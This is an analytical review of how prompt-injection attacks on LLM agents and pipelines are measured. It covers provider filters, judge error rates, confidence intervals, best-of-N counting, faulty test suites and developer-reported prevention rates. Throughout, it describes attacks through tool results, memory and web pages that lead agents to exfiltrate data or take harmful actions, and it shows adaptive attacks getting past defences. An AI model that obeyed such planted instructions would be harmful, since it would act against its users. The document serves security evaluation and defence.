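Some apparent differences between models may come from the filters that cloud companies often use to screen requests before a model sees them. In *ChannelGuard*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) recorded what stopped each attack first in a pipeline running on five models. They reached GPT-5 through Microsoft's Azure service, which has such a filter, and ran the other four without one. The table covers 90 attacks through tool results and stored memory, with no defence added to the pipeline.

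| Model | Stopped by provider's filter | Handled by the model | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54 | 36 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | no filter | 90 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | no filter | 90 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | no filter | 84 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no filter | 90 | 0 |

Four of the models have an attack success rate of zero. Three of them resisted all 90 attacks without help, but for GPT-5 the filter blocked 54 of the 90. Because the filter acted first, nobody knows whether GPT-5 would have obeyed those 54. A company that moved its pipeline to another host could lose the filter's protection without changing the model or the agents.

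Hossain and colleagues suggest that a filter also explains the difference between the models in a harder test, where the attack was in the user's own request. The attack succeeded 33% of the time on GPT-5, 80% on Qwen and 77% on Llama. But the filter cannot explain the whole gap. According to their own records, it stopped 6 of the 30 attacks on GPT-5, and 10 succeeded. If those 6 had also succeeded, the rate would have been 53%, still well below the rates for the other two models.

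Their own defence, ChannelGuard, adds a filter to the pipeline. At each handoff, it compares every sentence with a list of 20 typical attack phrases and blocks close matches. It stopped all 30 tool-result attacks on every model and cut the success rate of attacks in the user's request to 3% on Qwen and 10% on Llama. Reworded attacks still succeeded 57% to 67% of the time on the three models tested, almost exactly as often as without the filter.

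The filter classifies the same text the same way whichever model runs the agents, but the number of attacks it blocked varied with the model. For one type of memory attack, it blocked 20 of 30 runs with GPT-5, 11 with Qwen and none with Llama. Hossain and colleagues suggest that earlier agents had changed the text before it reached the filter. If so, testing a filter by itself will not show how well it works in a particular pipeline.

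### An experiment that could settle the question

To separate these influences, researchers would have to test combinations of models, structures and filters while keeping the tasks, role descriptions, entry point and goal check the same. Three options for each would give 27 combinations. The structures could be a chain in which each agent sees only the previous message, the same chain with access to the original task and sources, and a chain that ends with an agent able to correct the result. The filter settings could be no filter, a provider's filter and a filter at each handoff. Open models would suit the test because researchers can run the same model with or without a provider-style filter.

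With 100 attacked tasks per combination, the experiment would need 2,700 runs, plus runs without an attack. That is practical, since *Don't Trust Your Upstream* used 9,000. The researchers should test planted instructions and false claims separately, because a correcting agent may be able to check one and not the other. They should also record results at each handoff. Some runs should mix models, so that a strong saboteur is paired with a weak correcting agent.

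Results from McAllister and colleagues suggest that the safety ranking of models changes with the pipeline's structure. Under attack, the largest Qwen model solved fewer problems than the 2B model when there was no fixer, and more than any other model when there was one. If this pattern holds, an owner can't choose the safest model without also considering the structure.

The researchers would then have to repeat the experiment with attacks adapted to each combination. In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which arrangement was weakest depended on the model at first, but stronger attacks narrowed the differences between arrangements.

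## When do two success rates measure the same thing?

Studies that disagree about whether pipelines spread an attack often also disagree about what to count. The ten-agent study used a different definition of success for each of its four attacks. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft ask when it makes sense to compare two attack success rates. They treat each rate as an estimate, because a tester runs a limited number of attacks and uses the result to draw a conclusion about attacks that nobody ran.

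### What a success rate estimates

A success rate estimates the probability that a certain type of attack succeeds. That probability depends on the threat model (the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources), the success criterion and how the tester counts repeated tries. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison of two rates is sound if the underlying quantities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate accurately estimates its own quantity (measurement validity). They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial, in which a new drug's two-year survival rate should not be judged against the old drug's three-year rate, however many patients took part.

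Their examples are all jailbreaks. The two conditions apply equally to pipelines, but a pipeline has more parts that need to match.

| What to match | Jailbreak test | Poisoned-chain test |
|---|---|---|
| System | One model and its settings | Every agent, its role, the handoffs and any filters |
| Goals | A set of harmful requests | Ordinary tasks paired with attacker's goals |
| Attacker | The user | Whoever controls the entry point |
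| Success | The model complies | A harmful action, a false answer or a corrupted agent along the way |
| One try | One response | One run of the whole pipeline |

Attack success rates reported for one model can differ without contradicting one another, because the same model name can cover several systems and the attacker can change. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 5 (the report that accompanies a new model) that an automated attacker succeeded in 0.56% of its attempts across 40 coding scenarios. In September it reported 2.68% for the same model and scenarios, but by then the tests included filters that pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which served 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5. The filters probably explain much of the rise, because Claude Sonnet 5, whose requests never went to the older model, scored 0.31% in July and 0.3% in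 September. A stronger attacker then succeeded against Opus 5 in 90.93% of attempts on the same 40 scenarios.

Success criteria can differ just as much. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the full account of the public contest that NIST summarised, counts an attack as successful only if the agent takes the harmful action and the attack stays hidden from the user. If the library's sender wrote to the stranger and then mentioned it to the librarian, the attack would fail by this standard but succeed by AgentDojo's.

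A study's test cases may not fit its claim. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" requests about political activities from a published jailbreak study. They found that complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly acceptable. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety. Likewise, a success rate measured with harmless goals, as in the study by Kurakin and colleagues, is not comparable to a success rate for stealing data.

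### One try or several hundred

If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1%, a single try succeeds 1% of the time, but 392 tries produce at least one success 98% of the time.

A published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat reported success rates of 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation, and concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective. For GCG, the testers judged one response to each harmful request. For Generation Exploitation, they collected 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, most of which control how randomly the model chooses its words. They then judged only the response that a scoring model rated highest. Chouldechova and colleagues object that the first figure is a one-try rate and the second is in effect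 a best-of-392 rate. Generation Exploitation may still be the better method, but we can't tell from these figures.

The researchers reran part of the experiment with different settings. The one-try rate stayed near 20% under all but the most random settings, while the rate over 49 tries rose with randomness. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed, but it gave many otherwise hopeless requests a small chance, which adds up over 49 tries. In another test, on Llama 2 7B Chat, they sent harmful requests 50 times each without a jailbreak, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, which also allowed about 50 tries, had reported 88% for the best method on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Still, the result shows that a method tested over many tries has to beat plain repetition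 over the same number of tries.

The formula also assumes that every case has the same p. Suppose the average one-try rate over 100 cases is 1%. If each case has a 1% chance, making 392 tries per case will produce at least one success in about 98 cases. If one case always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the same number of tries will produce a success in only one case. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore gives each request its own probability and estimates how widely these probabilities vary before predicting the result of more tries.

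Attacks on agents can be very uneven in this way. The July results for Opus 5 come from 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. If every scenario had had the same 0.56% chance of success per attempt, about 27 would have had at least one success, but only 13 did. In Anthropic's tests of agents that operate a computer through its screen, 0.54% of attempts succeeded. Equal chances would have produced successes in about 9 of the 14 scenarios, but every success was in the same one. An owner can often fix one weak scenario, but would find it much harder to remove a small weakness spread over all of them.

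The share of attempts that succeed and the number of scenarios with at least one success can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added a safeguard to Claude Mythos 5 in the coding tests, the share fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of scenarios rose from 8 to 11. Both changes may be chance, but a reader who saw only one could draw the wrong conclusion. Some developers don't publish either measure. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 instead gives a robustness score, where higher is better.

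*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an attack as a success only if every try succeeds. If each try has a 50% chance of success, the rate over five tries is 3% under this rule and 97% under the "at least one try" rule. The right rule depends on the attacker's goal. A thief needs only one email to go out, but someone who wants a pipeline to give every customer the same false answer needs the attack to work nearly every time.

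Unlike a single model, a pipeline can rerun a step after an error, which may give the attacker several tries within what the tester records as one run. Two pipelines built from identical agents could then have different one-run success rates because one retries more often.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Even if two tests share a threat model and a way of counting, their judges can err by different amounts. Let a be the true attack success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge marks as successful, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it also marks as successful. The tester should then expect to report

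expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems both succeed 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each system. The first system nevertheless scores 60% and the second 46%. These figures imply a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first system, and 76% and 16% on the second:

0.90 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 60%

0.76 × 0.50 + 0.16 × 0.50 = 46%

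The judge causes the whole 14-point gap, and publishing its overall accuracy would not have revealed this. Real judges can also be less accurate on some systems than on others. One set of jailbreak researchers noticed that their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of answering safely for compliance, a mistake they rarely saw with other models.

False positives matter most when attacks seldom succeed, as is often the case with current models. Suppose that the true rate is 2%, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 5%:

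0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 6.7%

The reported rate is more than three times the true one, and nearly three quarters of the recorded successes are failed attacks. A perfect defence would bring the true rate to zero, but the tester would still report 5%, which would look like a reduction of only 25%.

If the tester knows both error rates, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

a = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

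*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with both error rates estimated from a sample that people have also labelled. When attacks rarely succeed, the corrected rate is very sensitive to the FPR. With a reported rate of 6.7%, the correction gives 2% if the FPR is 5%, but 3.1% if the FPR is 4% and 0.8% if it is 6%. People would have to label about 1,800 failed attacks to estimate an FPR of 5% to within one percentage point.

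A judge's error rates measured on one system may not hold for others. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested reusing them across systems, with judges that marked exam answers as right or wrong. For biology questions, the difference between one judge's TPR and FPR was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. A difference of 0 would mean that the judge could not tell right answers from wrong ones. In one subject, correcting the comparison with the same error rates for both models put them in the wrong order with high confidence. Exam marking differs from judging attacks, but the correction uses the same algebra.

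How much the judge's errors affect a pipeline test depends on the attacker's goal. A program that checks for an email to the attacker's exact address should have a false positive rate close to zero, but it will miss an email to a misspelled address, so its reported success rate will tend to be too low. When the goal is a false statement, the false positives include every run in which the pipeline made the same mistake without being influenced by the attack. An error-prone pipeline will therefore look more vulnerable than a more accurate one, even if attacks work equally well on both. A defence can also change the judge's error rates. For example, a defence that makes agents quote the suspicious text in a warning could raise the false positive rate of any judge that searches for that text.

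### What zero successes show

Chance also separates a measured rate from the true one, and small tests leave it a lot of room. A common way to express this is the 95% Wilson interval. If a share p̂ of n runs succeeded, and z = 1.96, the interval is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

When no attack succeeds, the lower end is zero and the upper end simplifies to 3.84 / (n + 3.84).

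| Result | Upper end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 56% |
| 0 of 5 | 43% |
| 0 of 20 | 16% |
| 0 of 40 | 8.8% |
| 0 of 100 | 3.7% |
| 0 of 381 | 1.0% |

The figure for 40 runs also appears in *DefenseComposer* (2026), a study of combined defences against injection. The more familiar interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, has zero width when the estimate is zero, as if the true rate were known exactly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Wilson or simple Bayesian intervals for small tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses Wilson intervals for yes-or-no outcomes.

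These intervals make some of the earlier results less conclusive. Wang's pairs of agents with no successes in three runs could have true rates above 50%. In the web-page relay test, the attack succeeded in 3 of 20 runs on GPT-5-mini and 0 of 20 on Claude Haiku 4.5, but if the two models were equally vulnerable, a gap at least that large would appear about 23% of the time. The published attack failed in all five trials against CaMeL agents, which is compatible with a true rate of 43%, so that result is convincing only because of CaMeL's design.

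A success rate of zero can also mean that the agent never reached the planted text. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested 20 scenarios, planting the text in the result of one of the first five steps. No attack succeeded at the fourth or fifth step. But in one scenario, the agent reached the third step only because its ordinary task needed three tools, which suggests that agents on shorter tasks often finished before the later steps. If so, the zeros are weak evidence of how agents respond to text that arrives late, whatever their confidence intervals.

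Pooling the two positions and reporting 0 of 40, with an upper limit of 8.8%, would also be wrong, because both use the same 20 scenarios. The Wilson interval assumes that runs are independent, but repeated runs of one task share the same instructions, planted text and tools, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If a tester runs five tasks 20 times each and sees no successes, the interval for 100 independent runs ends at 3.7%. But if repeats of a task always gave the same result, the tester would have only five independent observations, and the interval would end at 43%. The correct upper limit will usually lie between these two figures, but the tester cannot tell where from a test with no successes, because every run came out the same.

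When *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models play strategic games, corrected its intervals for repeated trials of the same game, those for results on individual models became a median of 4.1 times wider. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that even corrected intervals tend to be too narrow when there are only a few groups of related runs. Its remedy is to use earlier tests to estimate the variation between groups.

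Large suites have this problem too. AgentDojo's original 629 cases share 27 attacker goals, and ACIArena's 1,356 cases share 28 attacks. Adding more tasks to either suite would narrow the interval, but would not help much in predicting how often a new goal or attack would succeed.

### Comparisons under fixed conditions

These concerns mostly don't matter when a team changes one agent in its own pipeline, reruns the same attacks with the same judge, and needs to know only whether the change helped. If the judge's error rates stay the same, the reported difference is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, a fall in the true rate from 20% to 10% appears as a fall from 22% to 13.5%. The reported fall is in the right direction but slightly too small, at 8.5 percentage points instead of 10.

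If a team runs the same attacks before and after a change, it can also make a paired comparison, which Bowyer and colleagues describe for before-and-after tests of models. Suppose 20 of 100 attacks succeed before the change and 12 succeed after it. If the change stopped 8 attacks and let no new ones through, a result this one-sided would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. If it stopped all 20 but let 12 others through, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five. The two success rates are the same in both cases, so the team has to compare the attacks one by one to tell them apart.

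Keeping the test conditions fixed is difficult. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a jailbreak benchmark whose designers standardised the length of responses because longer ones led to lower success rates. They suspect that the judge's error rate changed with length, since extra words at the end of a harmful answer should not make it harmless. A new agent that writes longer reports could lower a pipeline's measured success rate in the same way. Even an identical test doesn't guarantee a fair comparison over time, because a developer may have trained the newer model on the test cases, perhaps by accident.

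A team can therefore use rough rates to decide which of two versions to keep, at least against the attacks it tried, but buyers can't use them to judge whether that team's pipeline is safer than another company's.

### What a report has to state

For outsiders to compare its rate with another, a report needs to give at least this information:

- **System:** the version of each model, the role of each agent, what passes at each handoff, and any filter or substitute model that may handle a request.
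- **Attacker:** the entry point, what the attacker can see, and whether the attacker developed the attacks on the same cases that produced the score.
- **Success:** the action or claim that counts, where in the pipeline it must appear, and whether the attack must stay hidden.
- **Counting:** what one try includes, how many tries each case received, whether one success was enough, and which runs the testers left out.
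- **Judge:** its TPR and FPR for each system and defence, with the number of human labels behind them.
- **Sample:** the numbers of successes and runs, the numbers of different tasks and attack texts, and an interval that allows for repeated runs.

Two tests can measure the same thing with different procedures, as long as they define the event they count in the same way and each has a check that reliably detects it. For example, a payments pipeline and an email pipeline need different goal checks, but both can measure how often a planted web page causes an unauthorised transfer of information.

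The most useful addition is the outcome of every run, labelled by task, attack and try. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the records from existing studies were not detailed enough to reanalyse. With run-by-run results, a reader could convert a best-of-200 rate into a one-try rate, or check whether all the successes came from a single scenario.

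## How much of a prevention rate comes from the test suite?

A prevention rate depends on the test suite as well as the defence. When researchers change the suite but keep the same defence and model, the reduction in successful attacks can fall from nearly 90% to almost nothing. The clearest evidence comes from *Indirect Prompt Injections*, which tested the same defences on four suites and then looked for faults in the suites. Its main results are for GPT-4o, which is now old, so they show how much a suite can change a result, not how safe current models are.

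### The same defences on four suites

The paper's own defence is a sanitiser, a language model placed between the agent and its tools. It receives the user's task and each tool result, and rewrites the result to leave out any instructions unrelated to the task. The agent sees only the rewritten version. The researchers compared the sanitiser with three kinds of defence that An and colleagues also tested: repeating the user's task, delimiters and a detector.

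The four suites were InjecAgent, AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench and tau-bench. Tau-bench tests agents in long conversations with users, and the researchers added attacks to it that try to steal data. The table gives the attack success rates for GPT-4o.

| Defence | InjecAgent | AgentDojo | tau-bench | Agent Security Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 57.7% | 56.1% | 67.5% |
| Repeating the user's task | 1.0% | 27.8% | 52.7% | 66.9% |
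| Delimiters | 5.1% | 41.7% | 52.6% | 73.6% |
| Detector | 3.1% | 8.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
| Sanitiser | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.3% |

Repeating the user's task reduced successful attacks by 88% on InjecAgent, 52% on AgentDojo, 6% on tau-bench and 1% on Agent Security Bench. Researchers who tested this defense on only one of these suites could have judged it excellent, fair or useless, depending on which they chose.

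No attack on tau-bench succeeded against either the detector or the sanitiser. But the detector also blocked most ordinary work. The agent completed only 6.9% of ordinary tasks with the detector, compared with 59.1% with the sanitiser and 51.7% with no defence.

On InjecAgent, attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time against undefended GPT-4o and 69.3% of the time against undefended Llama 3.3 70B. A more emphatic version of the same attacks lowered the rate for GPT-4o to 3.8% but raised it for Llama to 93.0%, so which version is stronger depends on the model. The researchers suspect that the emphatic version is too obviously malicious to work well on recent models.

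### Faults in the suites

The sanitiser's worst result, on Agent Security Bench, is partly due to the suite itself. Some of the attacker's tools are harmless, so text that recommends them contains nothing the sanitiser should remove. But the suite still counts any call to one of these tools as a successful attack.

A more serious fault affects the undefended rate. In this suite, the agent divides its task into steps and chooses tools for each, but the software then adds the attacker's tool to every step, whether or not the agent chose it. The researchers wrote a corrected version in which the agent chooses freely from all the tools, including the attacker's.

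| Model | Original suite, no defence | Original suite, sanitiser | Corrected suite, no defence | Corrected suite, sanitiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.5% | 16.3% | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.6% | 9.4% | 52.9% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.9% | 4.8% | 10.8% | 3.0% |

GPT-4o looked slightly easier to attack than Llama on the original suite, but on the corrected suite attacks succeeded almost six times as often against Llama as against GPT-4o. The researchers noticed that Llama sometimes called every available tool at every step, which would include the attacker's tool even if the planted text had no influence. If some of the calls counted in Llama's 52.9% happened this way, they were not successful attacks. Running the same tasks with the attacker's tool available but no planted text would show how often Llama calls the tool anyway.

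The correction also affects the two kinds of prevention rate differently. With the sanitiser, the share of attacks that failed against GPT-4o rose from 84% to 97%, while the reduction from the undefended attack success rate fell only from 76% to 72%. The reduction is the better guide here, because the fault had inflated attack success rates by similar proportions with and without the defence. The rise to 97% could be misread as a large improvement in the defence.

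The paper's main table misreports the undefended attack success rate on Agent Security Bench as 68.8%. The detailed results give 67.5%, and 68.8% is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed under attack. The same mix-up seems to affect the figures for existing defences. With explicit instructions to ignore injections, the main table gives an attack success rate of 59.3%, but the detailed results give 66.3%. The sanitiser's rate is 16.3% in both places.

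Most of AgentDojo's faults affect the task check. In some cases the planted text replaces information the agent needs. For example, one task is to pay a bill, but the attack overwrites the amount, so the agent cannot pay the bill even if it ignores the attacker. Another task is to send a colleague a summary, and the check requires exactly one new message in the colleague's inbox, so an agent that sends the right summary fails if it also sends the attacker's link.

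Correcting these faults raised undefended GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%, while the attack success rate stayed at 34%. (This test used a different attack from the one behind the 57.7%.) The sanitiser seemed to raise utility under attack by 7 percentage points on the original suite, but the gain was only 0.4 points on the corrected suite. There, the sanitiser also lowered the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 82.0% to 67.1%.

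In InjecAgent, some of the attacker's requests look reasonable in context. A user may ask for the latest email about a project, and the email may contain a request to give an emergency vehicle priority at certain junctions. Without more information about the user's job, neither an agent nor a filter can identify the request as malicious. The researchers attribute the sanitiser's few failures on this suite to such cases.

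They recommend against using InjecAgent or the published Agent Security Bench figures in future security tests, and offer their corrected AgentDojo as a replacement. This advice suits them because their defence did worst on Agent Security Bench. But the fault they describe is real, and their correction slightly lowered the sanitiser's own reduction.

### A different attack on the same suite

The researchers also ran two of AgentDojo's standard attacks on GPT-4o. The percentages in brackets are reductions from the undefended rate.

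| Defence | Attack used for the four-suite comparison | Attack used for the corrected suite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 34.2% |
| Repeating the user's task | 27.8% (52%) | 23.7% (31%) |
| Delimiters | 41.7% (28%) | 19.0% (45%) |
| Detector | 8.0% (86%) | 14.0% (59%) |
| Sanitiser | 0.0% (100%) | 0.0% (100%) |

Repeating the task worked better than delimiters against the first attack but worse against the second. Both columns are for the original suite, but they come from different sets of runs. With the task repeated and no attack present, the agent completed 85.5% of tasks in one set and 81.5% in the other, so the attack may not account for all of the change.

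Stronger attacks got past the sanitiser. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, the researchers applied three attacks of increasing strength, moving to the next only when the previous one had failed. The standard attack never succeeded, but the cumulative success rate rose to 12.5% after the second attack and 30.0% after the third, which was adaptive. Undefended GPT-4o was easiest to attack in the Slack environment, so the rate for the whole suite might be lower. Even so, the paper's claim of "perfect security" applies only to the suites' own attacks.

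PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model to find planted text and then deletes it, did much worse in the same test. Its designers had reported a 0.47% attack success rate on AgentDojo. On the Slack tasks, the standard attack succeeded 8.0% of the time, and the three attacks together succeeded 75.5% of the time. Most of the increase came from the second attack, before the adaptive one. The researchers conclude that their attacks get past "all existing defenses", but they report results for only these two.

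### Reweighting published results

A suite's designers also decide how many cases to write for each kind of attack, and those numbers affect the total. In Wang's tests, undefended DeepSeek obeyed 0 of 24 attacks through stored memory, 8 of 8 through a tool result, 8 of 8 through a web page relayed to a second agent, and 1 of 28 that first asked for more privileges. Counting every run equally gives

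(0 + 8 + 8 + 1) / (24 + 8 + 8 + 28) = 17/68 = 25%

If the four scenarios count equally, the rate is

(0% + 100% + 100% + 3.6%) / 4 = 51%

A suite with only the middle two scenarios would give an attack success rate of 100%. The share of attacks that failed is therefore 75%, 49% or 0%, depending on which scenarios the suite includes, although DeepSeek behaved the same way each time and had no defence.

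The weights also affect the measured benefit of a defence. Suppose a suite has several groups of cases. If group k has weight wₖ, undefended rate uₖ and defended rate dₖ, then

overall reduction = 1 − (Σ wₖdₖ) / (Σ wₖuₖ)

The overall reduction is an average of the groups' reductions, with each group weighted in proportion to wₖuₖ, its share of the attacks that succeed without a defence. A group in which attacks rarely succeed therefore has little influence on the reduction, even if it contains many cases. It has much more influence on the share of attacks that failed, because most of its attacks fail even without a defence.

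The effect appears in AgentDojo, a real test suite. *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports these results for the defense of repeating the user's task, with GPT-4o and the second of the two standard attacks.

| Environment | Cases | No defence | Task repeated | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 144 | 37.7% | 24.1% | 36% |
| Slack | 105 | 60.6% | 45.4% | 25% |
| Travel agency | 140 | 26.9% | 20.5% | 24% |
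| Office workspace | 560 | 11.6% | 4.9% | 57% |
| Average of the four environments | | 34.2% | 23.7% | 31% |
| All 949 cases pooled | 949 | 23.3% | 14.6% | 37% |

The paper reports the average of the four environments' rates. Pooling the cases instead lowers the undefended rate by almost a third, because more than half of the cases come from the workspace environment, where attacks seldom succeed. Neither method is wrong, but comparing a pooled rate from one paper with an average from another introduces a difference unrelated to the systems.

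### Using part of a suite

Testers often run only part of a suite to save money, which also changes how much each kind of attack counts toward the prevention rate. *CASPIAN* used 258 of ACIArena's 1,356 attacked cases, covering eight of the suite's 28 attacks, all from its instruction-injection part. Exfiltration makes up 53% of these cases, hijacking 35% and disruption 12%. Disruption makes up at least 43% of the full suite.

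An and colleagues' results for MetaGPT show how the mix of attack goals in a test suite could change a prevention rate. In their tests, repeating the user's task made hijacking and disruption succeed less often but exfiltration succeed more often. Overall, the defence reduces successful attacks by 63% if the three goals count equally and by 40% if they are weighted in the proportions of the *CASPIAN* cases. In a suite with only exfiltration attacks, it would appear to increase successful attacks by 19%.

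*CASPIAN* measures detection rather than prevention, and its monitor is less sensitive to the mix of attacks. With the false alarm rate set at 5%, the monitor caught 81% of exfiltration attacks, 86% of disruption attacks and 87% of hijacking attacks in AutoGen, so changing their proportions could move the total by only a few points. The part of ACIArena used in the test leaves out that suite's corrupted role descriptions and altered messages, so the ACIArena results don't cover those attacks.

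In the same study, and at the same false alarm rate, PromptArmor caught 36% of attacks in AutoGen and 30% in LLM Debate. These are not prevention rates, because some of the attacks it missed may have failed anyway. Still, anyone who had seen only the published 0.47% from AgentDojo would have expected it to catch far more.

### Thousands of copies of one attack

A large number of attacks may contain only a few different ideas. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which a team from three universities, including Waterloo, ran two automated attackers against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, in 560 practice tasks. One attacker succeeded in 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while the other succeeded in 33% and produced 4,282.

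The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both against three unfamiliar attacks. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. The most effective attack succeeded against it in 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%), and against the other copy in 11 (27.5%). The researchers had chosen these 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. If the two copies were equally vulnerable and the results independent, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in nine. But the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups they tried, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

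They think the automated attackers tend to reuse one successful trick with new wording. Both attackers get a reward for variety, but the reward depends on differences in wording. The designers of one attacker found that it could earn this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The Waterloo team instead groups successful attacks by technique and rewards the attacker for finding a new one. Training the agent on these attacks and teaching it to check each action against the user's request kept the success rate of standard attacks below 0.5% on AgentDojo. Attackers that revised their text about 250 times still succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

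This experiment is about training, but duplicates distort a test in a similar way. Suppose 90 of the 100 attacks in a suite are rewordings of one technique and the other 10 each use a different one. A defence that recognises only the common technique stops 90% of the attacks but only one of the 11 techniques, or 9%. The 90% would be a fair estimate only if real attackers used the common technique nine times out of ten, and they would have little reason to do so once the defence was in use.

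### A 100% claim based on 55 attacks

A perfect score on a small test suite can be weak evidence that a defence works. *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2025) reports "100% mitigation" across 400 runs. It describes two versions of its defence, one with a coordinator agent that screens each request before the chatbot sees it and one with a guard agent that checks the chatbot's answer.

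The tests used two chatbots, ChatGLM-6B and Llama2-13B, which the paper says were released in 2022 and 2023. Half of the 400 runs had no defence, so the claim rests on the other 200, which reused 55 distinct attacks. Without the defence, attacks succeeded in 55 of 200 runs, with rates of 20% to 30% depending on the setup. The defence therefore had only about 55 successful runs to prevent. If each attack either always worked or never did, those runs would represent about 15 distinct attacks. Even if the defence stopped all 15, the 95% interval for zero successes would include a defence that lets through 20% of effective attacks of the same kind.

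A simple filter also scored 100%. The researchers had written its rules from patterns in the same collection of attacks, so matching those patterns was enough to catch them. The tie mainly suggests that the test was too easy to tell the defences apart, although the researchers interpret it as evidence that thorough detection matters more than a sophisticated architecture.

In the paper's breakdown by category, no attack succeeded in three of the ten categories even without a defence. The breakdown also implies 110 successes in 380 undefended cases, which doesn't match the 55 in 200 reported elsewhere. The researchers write that the defence preserved normal service for harmless requests, but give no figures. They acknowledge that adaptive and indirect attacks remain to be studied.

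### What developers report for recent models

Developers publish prevention rates for their own models, usually in system cards, and choose the tests themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October system card update, has a section on prompt injection. A Chinese news report on the update, 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, gives scores of 97.13% for Sol and 95.80% for Luna on indirect injection, and 99.99% and 99.79% on direct attacks, in which the attacker is the user.

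If these scores are the share of attacks that failed, indirect attacks succeeded 2.87% of the time against Sol and 4.20% against Luna. For the previous generation, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's August figures of 3.77% for Sol and 2.94% for Luna. The two sets of figures are comparable only if OpenAI used the same attacks, tasks and judge both times. If it did, Sol appears to have become about a quarter less vulnerable and Luna over 40% more so. If the attacker was stronger in October, the results could hide an improvement in both models.

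An average can also hide differences in prevention depending on where attacks enter. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 in OpenAI's June system card on attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services, and 0.910 on attacks through function calls. A suite of only connector attacks would have shown perfect prevention.

The models may also have been trained on attacks like the ones in these tests. OpenAI generates many of the test attacks with GPT-Red, a model it trained as an automated attacker. It also used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, so a low success rate for GPT-Red shows that GPT-5.6 resists an attacker it was trained against. GPT-Red is a strong attacker, which succeeded in 84% of unfamiliar scenarios in one test, compared with 13% for people. But a different attacker could still succeed more often. The Hacker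 News (2026) quotes OpenAI as describing several of its indirect injection benchmarks as "saturated", with scores above 97%. Scores that high leave little room to measure improvement in the next model.

Results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, vary more widely. According to Superalign's summary of its system card, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded about 18% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was nearly 80% without safeguards and still above 50% with them. Willison describes a public challenge in which people emailed an assistant running on Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret, and none of the 6,000 attempts succeeded.

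One model has published rates of zero and nearly 80%, and both may be accurate. The email assistant was given written rules against revealing secrets or running commands on the basis of an email. The participants were volunteers and may have been less skilled than Anthropic's adaptive attacker. All 6,000 attempts tested one assistant with one secret, so they are much stronger evidence about that assistant than about other uses of the model.

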